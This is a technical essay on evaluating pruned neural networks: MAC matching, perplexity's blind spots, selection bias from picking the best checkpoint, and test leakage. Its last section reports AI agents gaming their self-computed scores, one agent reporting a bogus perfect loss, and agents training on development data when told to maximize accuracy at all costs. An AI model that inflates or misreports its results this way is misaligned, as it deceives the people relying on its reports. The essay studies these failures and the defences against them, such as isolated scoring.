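A pipeline's pruned network rarely has the same MAC count as its rivals' networks. The largest ResNet-50 that AgenticPruner's tolerance band accepts has 23% more MACs than the smallest. If one network has fewer MACs and higher accuracy than the other, the comparison at that point needs no correction. If the network with more MACs is also more accurate, the simplest solution is to prune the rival again to the same MAC count. Dividing accuracy by MACs doesn't help, because that ratio favors almost any small network, however inaccurate.

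The remaining option is to interpolate along the rival's curve. PruningBench reports that global ranking with a 10% floor reached 73.68% accuracy at a twofold cut in MACs and 71.81% at a threefold cut. If the original network has 4.13 billion MACs, those cuts leave 2.07 and 1.38 billion. A pipeline whose network has 1.77 billion is 57% of the way from the smaller to the larger, so it should be compared with an accuracy of 71.81 + 0.57 × 1.87 = 72.9%. Using the twofold result instead would overestimate the rival's accuracy at that size by 0.8 points.

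Interpolation is less reliable across a wide gap, because accuracy usually falls faster as compression increases. A straight line between the twofold and fourfold results gives 71.1% at a threefold cut, but the real figure was 71.8%. This error understates the rival's accuracy and so favors the new method. Evaluators should therefore test the rival at closely spaced points on both sides of the pipeline's network, and should not extend the line beyond the last point.

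### What perplexity hides

Even a full curve with error bars can mislead if it plots the wrong measure. Papers on pruned language models often rely on perplexity, which is cheap to compute because it needs only ordinary text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Lower perplexity is better. Because perplexity is based on the average loss over every token, damage to a few important tokens barely changes it. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains ten names and dates that a model must know, and pruning cuts the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.05. The average loss rises by 10 × 2.3 / 1,000 = 0.023, so a perplexity of 10 becomes about 10.2, although the model would now usually get those facts wrong. Improvements on other tokens can offset this increase.

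Jaiswal and colleagues built the LLM-KICK benchmark to look for such damage. The perplexity of their pruned Vicuna models changed little until somewhere between 45% and 60% sparsity. They then tested the models on several tasks, averaging three runs and accepting a loss of up to 5%.

| Task | Highest acceptable unstructured sparsity |
|---|---|
| Factual questions (FreebaseQA) | 20–25% |
| Open-ended conversation, graded by GPT-4 | About 25% |
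| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 20–40% |
| Questions with the relevant documents supplied | About 40% for the 7B model, 50% for the 13B model |

On factual questions, the pruned models failed at about half the sparsity that seemed safe based on perplexity. Summaries of news articles remained good, though quality fell faster on long articles. Pruning therefore seems to damage the model's stored knowledge more than its ability to use text in the prompt. A system that looks up documents may tolerate much more pruning than one that relies on the model's stored knowledge. None of the N:M patterns passed on any of these tasks.

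Later work confirms that perplexity is an unreliable guide to task accuracy. Mozaffari and colleagues recalculated the weights of LLaMA 3.2 1B after Wanda had pruned its feed-forward layers in a 2:4 pattern. Perplexity worsened from 30.4 to 48.2, but average accuracy on six tasks rose by 3.2 points. On Gemma 3 1B, the same procedure improved perplexity from 60.7 to 23.3 but lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. They advise readers to give more weight to the accuracy results.

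The choice of text can also make a model look better than it is. *GRASPrune* compares Wikipedia text with PTB, a collection of news text, for one pruning step. Using PTB gave a perplexity on PTB of 14.9 instead of 48.2, but the model did worse on all five question-answering tasks.

Replacing perplexity with another single number doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) measures how often compressed models give truthful and informative answers. When magnitude pruning went from 50% to 60% sparsity, the share of truthful answers rose from 43.6% to 50.7%. But the share of informative answers fell from 94.0% to 65.6%, and the share that were both fell from 39.0% to 25.5%. The truthfulness score probably rose because an answer that says nothing contains no false statement.

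A hidden weakness does more harm when a pipeline steers by the measure that hides it. The system in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, for example, used perplexity on 32 text samples to decide whether to undo a round of pruning. This is how the two models changed:

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity that guided the agent | 22.06 to 29.49 (+34%) | 27.90 to 53.09 (+90%) |
| Perplexity on the WikiText-2 test set | 9.72 to 19.06 (+96%) | 13.64 to 39.40 (+189%) |
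| MMLU | 77.38% to 56.67% | 71.29% to 44.43% |
| FreebaseQA | 50.56% to 25.16% | 32.43% to 2.08% |

The agent's own measure showed much less damage than the factual questions did. In the 4B run, the system undid only four of 40 rounds. Kodathala and Vunnam deserve credit for reporting FreebaseQA, because readers would not otherwise have seen the loss. Asking a few hundred factual questions from a development split after every round could have let the agent detect it too. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points, which is too large to rank two similar configurations but easily small enough to detect a fall of 25 points.

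## Choosing a checkpoint without inflating its score

Repeated runs show how much one model's score can vary, but a pipeline usually produces many models, because the search returns several candidates and each training run saves several checkpoints. Reporting the highest test score among them introduces selection bias. The size of this bias depends on the number of models compared, their similarity and the size of the test set.

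### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Suppose two checkpoints would each correctly classify 77.0% of all relevant photographs. On 50,000 test images, each score has a standard error of 0.19 points, so one checkpoint might score 76.9% and the other 77.2%. The developer keeps the second and reports 77.2%. Another sample might reverse the order, but the developer would again report the higher score. Over many samples, the reported accuracy averages about 77.1%, although neither checkpoint is better than 77.0%.

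This also happens when the candidates differ in quality. Let candidate k have true accuracy a_k and score a_k + e_k, where the error e_k averages zero. The highest score is at least the score of the truly best candidate, which on average equals the best true accuracy. The winner's true accuracy can't exceed the best true accuracy, so on average the winner's score is at least as high as its true accuracy. The bias is largest when all candidates are equally good and almost disappears when one is far ahead, because luck then rarely changes the winner.

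A short calculation limits its size. Assume that each error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and write E for the average over many test samples. For K candidates and any positive number t,

exp(t × E[max e]) ≤ E[exp(t × max e)] ≤ K × exp(t²σ²/2)

The left inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the right one because the largest of K positive numbers is no bigger than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

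E[max e] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K), or 2.61σ for 30 candidates. This bound holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, numerical integration gives an average largest error of about 2.04σ for 30 candidates.

The table applies the exact averages to models with 77% accuracy, for which σ is 0.19 points on 50,000 images and 1.9 points on 500 items.

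| Candidates | Bound | Expected maximum | Bias on 50,000 images | Bias on 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18σ | 0.56σ | 0.11 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.79σ | 1.16σ | 0.22 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 2.15σ | 1.54σ | 0.29 points | 2.9 points |
| 30 | 2.61σ | 2.04σ | 0.38 points | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 3.03σ | 2.51σ | 0.47 points | 4.7 points |

With the bound instead of the exact average, the bias for 30 candidates would be 0.49 points on 50,000 images and 4.9 points on 500 items. The number of candidates matters less than the size of the test set. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 adds about one σ to the bias, while shrinking the test set from 50,000 items to 500 multiplies the bias by ten.

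### Errors that candidates share

The table overstates the bias in most real cases, because developers score all their candidates on the same images. As in the paired comparison of two networks, only the images on which the candidates disagree can make one score higher than another. An unusually easy sample raises every score and so doesn't add to the bias.

If any two equally good candidates disagree on a fraction d of n items, meaning that one is right and the other wrong, the part of the error that matters has a standard deviation of

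τ = √(d / (2n))

and τ replaces σ in the calculation. In the invented example of two pruned networks that disagree on 8% of 50,000 images, τ is 0.09 points, and the bias for 30 such candidates falls from 0.38 points to 0.18. On 500 items it falls from 3.8 to 1.8. Checkpoints from neighboring epochs are more alike. If they disagree on only 2% of the items, the bias for 30 of them is about 0.09 points on 50,000 images and 0.9 points on 500 items.

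Developers can measure d directly from the stored answers of two checkpoints. For readers who have only a published table, the larger figure is a cautious limit.

### Epoch, configuration, seed and operating point

Developers can make this kind of choice at four stages, and each leaves a different trace in a paper.

Picking the best epoch is the easiest form of selection to overlook, because training code often does it automatically. A 100-epoch run that scores the network after each epoch produces 100 candidates, though most are nearly identical to their neighbors. The usual signs are phrases such as "best accuracy" or "early stopping", and a learning curve whose peak, rather than its last point, matches the number in the table.

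A pipeline that picks a configuration chooses among networks with different shapes. Some really are better than others, so much of the gain from choosing may be genuine. The reported score may still be inflated if the algorithm's last step returns the most accurate candidate and the paper names no separate data for scoring candidates.

Runs that differ only in their random seed use the same configuration, so their scores differ only by chance. In Picard's experiment with 50 seeds, the best ResNet-50 scored 0.21 points above the average, close to the 2.25 standard deviations expected for the highest of 50 draws. Some seeds do produce slightly better weights, so part of that advantage may be real for anyone who downloads that particular network, but the best seed's score still overstates the method's performance by about 0.2 points. Papers that report the best seed sometimes mention "the best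 of five runs", but more often they print a single number with no spread.

Developers can also compare their method with a rival at several compressed sizes and report only the size where its lead is largest. An oddly precise target, such as a 57.3% cut in MACs, or a different target for every network may be a sign of this, although hardware limits can also produce such targets.

Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, analyzed a similar choice, in which a researcher tests a new algorithm on many datasets and publishes some of the results. If the algorithm brings no improvement and the researcher publishes one result out of N, the chance of finding one that passes a significance test at level α is

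1 − (1 − α)^N

If a method has no real advantage, testing it on 20 independent datasets at α = 0.05 gives a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The problem remains if the researcher publishes the better half of the 20 results. Their average lead is about 0.77 standard deviations, although the true lead is zero, and a test on ten results requires only 0.52 for significance. Komiyama and Maehara also tried this on 66 real classification datasets. Gradient-boosted trees beat logistic regression on most of them, but a selected subset supported the opposite claim.

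### A benchmark win that disappeared

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured how much selection on test data had helped their own software. Their program, Orcetra, automates machine learning on tables of data. It tries standard models, such as random forests, with different settings and keeps the best one. They compared it with two established tools, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 public datasets, with a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, and the rest were ties. Significance tests of Orcetra against each rival gave p-values below 10⁻²⁰.

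Two faults in the protocol favored Orcetra. Orcetra's search scored every candidate on the test rows and reported the highest score, while the other tools chose their models on training data and used the test rows once. It also checked the clock only before starting a new candidate and never interrupted one that was running. As a result, it used a median of 120 seconds per dataset, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon, and one dataset took 1,351 seconds. Running four datasets at a time on one machine widened the gap, because when the processor was busy, the other tools tried fewer models to finish on time, while Orcetra took longer.

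Zhang and Zhao reran the 131 regression datasets to test a new step that combined several models. Orcetra's wins on these datasets rose from 70 to 91, but the new step never produced the winning model, and Orcetra's score was identical on 117 of them. The machine was busier during the rerun, and AutoGluon scored worse on 88 datasets. Merging the old and new files would have raised Orcetra's overall share of wins to 61.2%. A pruning team that reruns a rival method under a time limit on a shared GPU could overstate its own method's advantage in the same way.

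For a fair comparison, they reran 143 of the datasets. In the rerun, Orcetra chose its model on a validation split taken from the training rows, a separate process enforced the time limit, and every tool got an equal share of the processor. Orcetra's share of wins on these datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, compared with 28.0% for FLAML and 27.3% for AutoGluon. It beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost to it on 62, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

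To separate the two faults, Zhang and Zhao recorded both scores for every candidate in the new searches. On 104 datasets they could then compare three ways of choosing the model from the same search:

| How Orcetra chose its model | Datasets won |
|---|---|
| Highest test score | 37.5% |
| Highest validation score | 32.7% |
| Highest validation score, then retrained on all training rows | 40.4% |

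Using the test rows to choose the model therefore raised the win rate by 4.8 percentage points. Retraining the chosen model on the full training data, including the rows held out for selection, raised it by more, so choosing without the test rows and then retraining did better than choosing with them.

The researchers attribute most of the remaining drop to unequal computing time, but they infer this by subtraction, and one of their results fits it poorly. In an earlier 30-second comparison with no other jobs running on the machine, Orcetra and FLAML used almost the same median time, yet Orcetra won on 78.4% of the datasets. Either peeking helped Orcetra more in that experiment or something else also favored it.

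The new searches also show how large the selection bias in accuracy was. For each classification dataset, the researchers subtracted the test score of the model chosen on validation data from the highest test score in the search. The difference averaged 0.27 points, but it was zero on two thirds of the datasets and reached 3.25 points on one. It grew with the number of candidates, from 0.11 points with two candidates to 0.27 points with 80, though few searches ran that long.

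The formula σ√(2 ln K) had predicted 1.30 points for a typical dataset, about five times as much. Part of the gap arose because the prediction assumed 40 candidates, but the median search reached 16. With the exact average for 16 independent candidates, the prediction drops to about 0.85 points. The rest arose mainly because the candidates shared their test rows and because the comparison was with a model already picked as good on validation data, not with an average one. Zhang and Zhao conclude that the bound doesn't predict the actual bias but is useful for screening, because readers shouldn't trust a lead smaller than the bound without further evidence.

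A bias of 0.27 points still mattered, because Orcetra's median lead over its better rival on the classification datasets had been only 0.10 points. The tiny p-values did not reveal the bias, because a significance test across datasets can show that a lead is consistent, but a bias present on every dataset can also produce a consistent lead.

### Stopping early and keeping the best checkpoint

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect of several such faults on 2,047 two-class tabular datasets. It compared the AUC of a correct and a faulty procedure run on the same data. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

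Using the test data to decide when to stop training raised AUC by 0.008 on average, with gains on 76% of the datasets. Picking the best of ten configurations by test score raised it by 0.040, and reporting the best of ten seeds raised it by 0.045. In a separate experiment with random forests, the best of ten seeds gained only 0.016 and the best of 100 gained 0.026. Logistic regression gained nothing from extra seeds because every seed produces the same model.

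The figure for configurations is partly bias and partly real improvement, because the fair procedure in that experiment picked a configuration at random instead of choosing the best one. Roth estimates that real improvement accounts for about a tenth of the gain on datasets with 2,000 rows and nine tenths on those with 10,000. The baseline also looks doubtful. With only one configuration to choose from, the two procedures should tie, but the faulty one scored 0.021 lower. Roth attributes this to noise, which is implausible for an average over 2,047 datasets. The early-stopping experiment doesn't depend on this comparison.

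Roth also reports that the gain from picking seeds fell from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000, and concludes that it vanishes on larger datasets. If the gain shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rows, it would have fallen only to about 0.037. The larger sizes also came from a different group of datasets, so it is uncertain how fast the gain declines. The direction still agrees with the formula, and pruning researchers who test on 50,000 images should expect much less inflation than Roth found on a few thousand rows.

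None of these datasets involve neural networks that recover from pruning. The closest evidence on fine-tuning comes from *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026). The study fine-tuned language models with up to 14 billion parameters on small sets of mathematics and commonsense questions, saving 10 to 31 checkpoints in each run. The best and worst checkpoints in a typical run differed by 3.5 points of accuracy, so choosing among them looks worthwhile.

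They tested this on 75 runs by splitting the test questions in half at random, picking the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and comparing it with the final checkpoint on both halves. They used 200 random splits per run and swapped the roles of the two halves in each split. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the questions used for picking, but by 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34), so nearly all of its advantage was selection bias.

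Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on a separate validation set gave no clear improvement over the final checkpoint. Across 81 runs, it changed test accuracy by −0.01 points, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.24. Choosing by validation loss, which is common practice, lowered test accuracy by 0.76 points across 75 runs compared with the final checkpoint. A paper's selection rule could therefore beat selection by validation loss and still be no better than the final checkpoint.

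When Chang and colleagues increased the validation set from 32 questions to about 310, the checkpoint chosen by accuracy scored 0.32 points higher on the mathematical tasks. In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, increasing the set from 32 to 1,024 questions raised the chosen checkpoint's score by 0.87 points. Even then, that checkpoint scored only 0.09 points higher than the final one, and the interval for the difference included zero.

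The runs lasted at most 756 training steps, so the result may not carry over to a heavily pruned network that needs 200 epochs to recover. It still suggests that developers should have to show on new data that picking a checkpoint helps before they rely on it.

### Compared with the margins in pruning papers

| Choice | Evaluation data | Average inflation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration, about 16 candidates | Tables, typically 6,000 test rows | 0.27 accuracy points | Zhang and Zhao |
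| When to stop training | Tables, typically 1,900 rows | 0.008 AUC | Roth |
| Checkpoint, 10 to 31 candidates | Half of a test set, 250 questions or more | 1.29 accuracy points | Chang and colleagues |
| Any, 30 candidates that disagree on 8% of images | 50,000 images | 0.18 accuracy points | Calculated above |

On ImageNet, selection bias is large enough to reorder neighboring rows in a results table. In AgenticPruner's table for ResNet-50, four competing methods score between 75.50% and 75.91%, separated by 0.10, 0.23 and 0.08 points. If one result came from the best of 30 checkpoints and the others from the last checkpoint, the order could easily be wrong. The same applies to the 0.10-point gap between AMC and random pruning ratios on MobileNetV2, and to the 0.27-point gap between MetaPruning and random ratios on ResNet-50. Selection bias is too small to explain leads of more than a point,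 which need another explanation, such as unequal fine-tuning.

Selecting the best checkpoint can inflate scores more for compressed language models, because many of their benchmarks contain only a few hundred or a few thousand questions. On 500 questions, the best of 30 equally good candidates can appear nearly two points better than it is, even when the candidates share most of their errors. An agent that tests its edits on a small development split has the same problem. In *Scalpel and Brush*, some variants passed the development split but failed the hidden one.

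### How AgenticPruner chooses its winner

AgenticPruner uses accuracy to make two choices. First, it picks the most accurate candidate after a short fine-tuning, which for ResNet-50 meant the best of 22. Then, during the long final fine-tuning, it stops when validation accuracy no longer improves. The main text gives a patience of 10 epochs without improvement, while the appendix gives 20. Esmat and colleagues do not state whether the published network comes from the best epoch or the last one.

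These choices could inflate the published accuracy only if the pipeline made them on the official validation images, where that accuracy was measured. Esmat and colleagues do not say which images the pipeline used. Some details suggest that they came from the training data. The search ran on a 30% subset of the training images, and Esmat and colleagues write that they evaluated networks on that subset immediately after pruning. Their software list also includes a library for "Train/val splitting". However, the only validation set they describe is the official one, and they do not explain what "validation accuracy" means in their early-stopping rule. They list their code as public, so a reader could settle the question by checking which images it loads.

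Even if the pipeline used the official images throughout, the effect was probably small. The published log contains 12 of the 22 candidates for ResNet-50. Their scores after the short fine-tuning average 36.3% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the winner's 39.69% is 3.4 points above the average. Sampling 50,000 images would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.22 points, which is 2.4% of the variance in the scores. On average, the same share of the winner's advantage, about 0.08 points, would be luck with the images. The rest came from real differences between the networks or from chance in the short fine-tuning. The pipeline also trained the winner much longer and scored it again, so only part of the 0.08 points could have carried over to the new score.

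Early stopping might have added a similar amount. If 30 late checkpoints were equally good and any two of them disagreed on 2% of the images, picking the best would add 0.09 points. The network's running average of weights makes its late checkpoints more alike, which reduces this effect. Both choices together would probably have added less than 0.2 points to the reported 77.04%. The network beats its best rival by 0.62 points and the unpruned network by 0.91, so selection bias alone is unlikely to explain either margin.

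Esmat and colleagues disclose that they ran each experiment once, reported the best configuration within the band and did not measure variance across seeds. In their reproducibility checklist, however, they count the 22 valid candidates as multiple runs that provide estimates of variance. These candidates were different configurations measured after five epochs, so their spread can't show how much the final accuracy would vary if someone repeated the search.

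They also left their most accurate ResNet-50 out of the main results. In their comparison of tolerance bands, a band of ±1% produced a network with 77.82% accuracy and 2.04 billion MACs, which would have beaten every rival in the table by at least 1.4 points with a similar number of MACs. The main results instead use a network with 77.04% accuracy and 1.77 billion MACs.

### When every method picks its best score

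Selecting checkpoints on the test set can change how methods rank, even if everyone does it. Researchers sometimes defend the practice by arguing that the bias raises all scores equally. This can be roughly true when every method has the same number of candidates, the same test items and similar variation among its candidates, but few comparisons meet these conditions.

Compared methods usually differ first in how many candidates they choose from. Suppose a pipeline keeps the highest-scoring of 50 networks and a rival keeps the highest-scoring of five. If all the networks are equally good and any two disagree on 8% of the items, the pipeline will appear to lead by about 0.1 points on 50,000 images and one point on 500 items. Because a bigger compute budget allows more candidates, measured accuracy will also rise with budget even if the pipeline isn't finding better networks. Orcetra had an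 extreme version of this advantage because it used the test rows dozens of times, while each rival used them once.

Giving each method the same number of candidates to select from doesn't always make a comparison fair. In Roth's experiment, picking the best of 100 seeds raised AUC by 0.026 for random forests and not at all for logistic regression. Selection can raise the score of a method with unstable training more than that of a stable one, even though instability is a disadvantage for anyone using the method.

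This defense is weakest when the pruned network is compared with the unpruned one. The unpruned network is normally a single model with one score, while the pruned network is the best of several. Any claim that pruning did not reduce accuracy, or even improved it, therefore compares a selected score with an unselected one. Results copied from a rival's paper add more uncertainty, because the paper may not specify whether they come from the best epoch. If it doesn't, it is unclear which side the bias favors.

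### Remedies and their costs

The standard remedy is to make every choice on a development split held out from the training data. On ImageNet, holding out 50,000 images removes only 3.9% of the training set. Developers can still train on those images by retraining the chosen network on the full set, as Zhang and Zhao did, but this requires one more fine-tuning run.

In pruning, the unpruned network has usually already trained on the development images, so all candidates inherit weights that partly fit them. Their scores will therefore be too high, and candidates that preserve more of the memorized detail may look better than they are. Retraining the original network without the development images avoids this but requires a full training run. Splitting the official validation images into 25,000 for development and 25,000 for the final test takes less compute, but it raises the standard error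 of the final accuracy from 0.19 to 0.27 points, and the result is no longer directly comparable with published scores on all 50,000.

The simplest way to handle epoch selection is to fix the training length in advance and report the last epoch. This adds no work and, in experiments by Chang and colleagues, lost no measurable accuracy. A badly chosen length can stop training too early or let the network overfit, but a few trial runs scored on the development split reduce that risk.

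The developer should then use the test split only once, to compute a single number. Zhang and Zhao suggest tracing the test data through the code and counting how often a number computed from it influences a decision. In their own program, the fault was a single variable that contained the test rows. This check takes little time, but the single-use rule can be painful, because a developer disappointed by the final result can't change the pipeline and test on the same images as if they were new.

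Developers who have no data to spare can use cross-fitting:

1. Split the evaluation items at random into halves A and B.
2. Pick the best candidate on A and record its score on B.
3. Pick the best candidate on B and record its score on A.
4. Average the two recorded scores, and repeat with other random splits to reduce the dependence on one division.

Every item contributes to the final score, but no candidate is scored on the items used to select it. The result estimates how well the selection procedure does with half of the items, so it may slightly understate how well it would do with all of them. For checkpoints from one training run, this requires only the stored answers and no extra training. For a search like AgenticPruner's, selecting on each half may produce different candidates, and each would need its own long fine-tuning, which adds about 36 GPU-hours for ResNet-50.

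A fresh test set protects against inflated scores even when developers can't reconstruct which choices they made. For ImageNet, the obvious option is ImageNetV2, which Recht and colleagues built by repeating the original collection process. Each of its versions has 10,000 images. If two networks disagree on 8% of them, the standard error of the difference is 0.28 points, compared with 0.13 on the original validation set. ImageNetV2 can therefore confirm a lead of 1 point but not 0.3 points. All models score 11 to 14 points lower on it, so every network in the comparison needs a new score. Roth cites this drop as evidence that years of reusing the validation set had inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues attributed it mainly to slightly harder images, and found that models that did better on the old set generally also did better on the new one.

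Komiyama and Maehara propose a related check for selectively published results. An inspector runs the new algorithm on additional datasets and tests whether its average lead there matches the published one. They prefer this to correcting the published p-value, because the correction requires the number of results the researcher chose from, which outsiders rarely know, and is so strict that it also rejects many real improvements. In pruning, anyone with the released code could do this check by trying networks or compressed sizes that the paper doesn't include.

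The easiest step is to report the number of candidates and their average score next to the best one. For seeds, the mean should be the main result, with the best run in a separate column if the developers are releasing that model. For configurations, a full average would require the long fine-tuning of every candidate, which would take about 800 GPU-hours for AgenticPruner's 22 ResNet-50s, but the search log already contains the count and the average after the short fine-tuning. With the count and the size of the test set, readers can work out σ√(2 ln K) and see whether the claimed lead is larger.

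## Evaluating a pipeline in which an agent runs the experiments

In AgenticPruner, the language model can propose poor settings, but it cannot change how they are scored, because Esmat and colleagues wrote the scoring code in advance. Newer systems such as *Scalpel and Brush* and *CompressionBench* let agents write much of the code themselves.

An agent with this much freedom can inflate its score in ways that a search over a fixed list of settings can't. It reads every result before it designs the next experiment, so its choices gradually come to reflect the development data. If it also computes the score, a bug or a shortcut in its code can give a poor network a high score. If it has internet access, it may find data that its developers meant to withhold.

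*BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, describes three ways test information can reach a model. Samples from one source, such as two photographs of the same object, can end up in both the training and the test data. Test samples can also be near-copies of training samples, which a search for exact matches misses. Finally, an agent can learn about the test data by submitting many models for scoring, even if it never opens the test files.

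### Scores that the agent computes itself

Much of the evidence comes from agents that enter Kaggle competitions, where participants train models on public data and the organizers rank them on hidden test data. Like agents that compress networks, these agents try a model, check its score and try again, but they don't do compression. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which eight agents work in parallel and improve on one another's solutions.

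Toledo and colleagues found in 2025 that choosing an agent's final submission by its test score instead of its development score raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this gap to agents gaming the scores they report and to the same development data being used both to steer the search and to pick the winner. Noise adds to the problem, because a random split of the data can favor a weak solution. Even a perfect development score wouldn't recover all 9 to 13 points, because the submission with the highest test score is partly lucky on the test data, as is the best of several checkpoints.

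A bug can do more damage than noise. In a competition to predict which of two chatbots people would prefer, one agent reported a perfect loss of exactly 0.0. Its code stored the correct outcomes as text but configured the scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2, so the function found no matches and returned zero for any predictions. A search that relies on such scores would never replace this ordinary model as its best candidate. A pruning agent could make a similar mistake by loading and scoring the original checkpoint instead of the pruned one, and it would then report compression with no loss of accuracy.

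To prevent this, Hambardzumyan and colleagues took scoring away from the agents. They split the labeled data once, at random, and used the same split in every run. The agents train on 80% of it. When an agent submits a solution, a separate program runs it in an isolated environment, scores it on another 10% and returns only the score. The last 10% serves only to pick the final submission. The test data stays hidden from the agents and from the program that directs the search.

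They compared this procedure with one in which agents split the data and scored themselves. The table shows the average leaderboard position over 30 competitions, where 100 means first place.

| Search time | Agents score themselves | Separate scoring on fixed, hidden data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 |

The self-scoring agents didn't improve in the last 48 hours, while the others kept improving. The gains calculated from the table are 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, but the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Each average has a standard error of about four points, so this discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

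Hambardzumyan and colleagues also checked whether the agents had overfitted the data that guided the search. Picking the final submission on that data worked almost as well as picking it on the untouched 10%, so they attribute the earlier decline to noisy, inconsistent scoring rather than memorization. They add that overfitting may still become a problem with more compute. Because they changed the split, the scoring program and the final selection at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of each. Still, the small difference between the two ways of picking suggests that a developer with little data should set up separate scoring first and reserve a third split only if enough data is left.

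### Why repeated scoring may do little harm

Even with honest scoring, an agent that gets fifty scores from one development split could gradually overfit its choices to that split. This seems to happen rarely. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) propose that this is because successful strategies are short. An agent may run hundreds of experiments, but the strategy it ends up with is often a short list of familiar choices, such as an architecture, an optimizer and a learning rate, which can't hold much information about particular development items.

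The argument can be made precise. Suppose someone lists M models before seeing any development data. For one model scored on n items, the chance that its development accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that this happens to at least one of the M models is at most M times as large. Setting that total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

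ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

An agent designs each model after seeing earlier scores, so it doesn't choose from a fixed list. But if everything it learned from the development data fits into a short message, the number of possible final models is at most the number of possible messages. The bound then holds with M as the number of messages. Because M appears inside a logarithm, even millions of possible messages increase the bound only modestly.

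Bertran and colleagues tested the idea on eight tasks, including image classification and language modeling, with agents based on Claude Opus. One agent searched for good models and received a score for each. A second agent condensed the first agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent received this prompt and the training data, but not the development data or the first agent's code. It came within 5% of the original development result, or beat it, for 38 of the 41 models that had set a new best score during the searches. Fresh agents given an empty prompt only matched the first attempts of the original searches, so the short prompts conveyed the useful discoveries.

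In a second experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each new model beat the best one so far. It did as well as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. This feedback also makes M easy to count. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so 50 submissions with seven improvements allow about 14 million possible sequences of answers. At 95% confidence for all seven improvements together, the bound is 4.7 points on 5,000 development items, 1.5 points on 50,000 and 14.9 points on 500.

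The guarantee for the short prompts is much weaker. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token prompt on 5,000 items is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose, because it counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. The reassurance therefore comes mainly from the experiment, which was lenient by the standards of pruning papers. A model that scores 73.2% counts as a successful reproduction of one that scores 77%, while many published methods differ by less than a point.

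A pruning strategy often fits in a few tokens, as AgenticPruner's three settings for a convolutional network do. A list of 30,000 individual neurons is too long for that, although the rule that generated the list might be short enough.

### When the reassurance fails

The argument assumes that the agent learns about the development data only through the scores. In a stress test, Bertran and colleagues instead gave agents the development examples and told them to maximize development accuracy at all costs. The agents trained on the examples, and in 38 of 102 cases the development result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. The test shows that the protection can fail when an agent can open the files. It doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the researchers had also shrunk the development set on five of the eight tasks, in one case from 5,000 images to 200.

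The language model may also have seen the development data, or strategies tuned to it, during its own training, before the search starts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends checking explicitly for this contamination before trusting an agent's score. It notes that methods for detecting memorized test data are still unreliable and favors tests built after the model's training data ends. When researchers re-created a popular set of mathematics problems, some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new set.

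The more common danger is a small development split. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes the notes of an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent had to choose up to 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000 to make a small language model follow instructions better, using a fixed training recipe. It first tested on 50 prompts. The original model scored 48% and the model trained on an early selection scored 52%, a difference of two prompts. The standard error of each score is about 7 points.

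The agent spent roughly eight rounds trying to repeat or beat the 52%. It then switched to all 541 prompts, which lowered the standard error to 2.1 points. The original model scored 47.3%, and the training had made it worse whichever examples the agent chose. The best result, from a single update on eight examples, matched the original. A pruning agent could waste its budget in the same way, and even 541 items are too few to detect a loss of one point. According to the notes, a scoring script also returned stored results from earlier rounds, which a person reading only the final score would not notice.

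*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between development and test results across many runs. Six agents, all using the same language model, tried to improve 18 machine-learning baselines in areas such as privacy and fairness. Each had 100 attempts per run and three runs per task. The benchmark's own code scored the attempts and tested only the best candidate, after the search had ended. Improvements are expressed as fractions of the range between the worst and best possible scores, so 0.01 equals one percentage point when the measure is accuracy.

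| Agent | Mean improvement on test data | Mean gap between development and test |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.040 |

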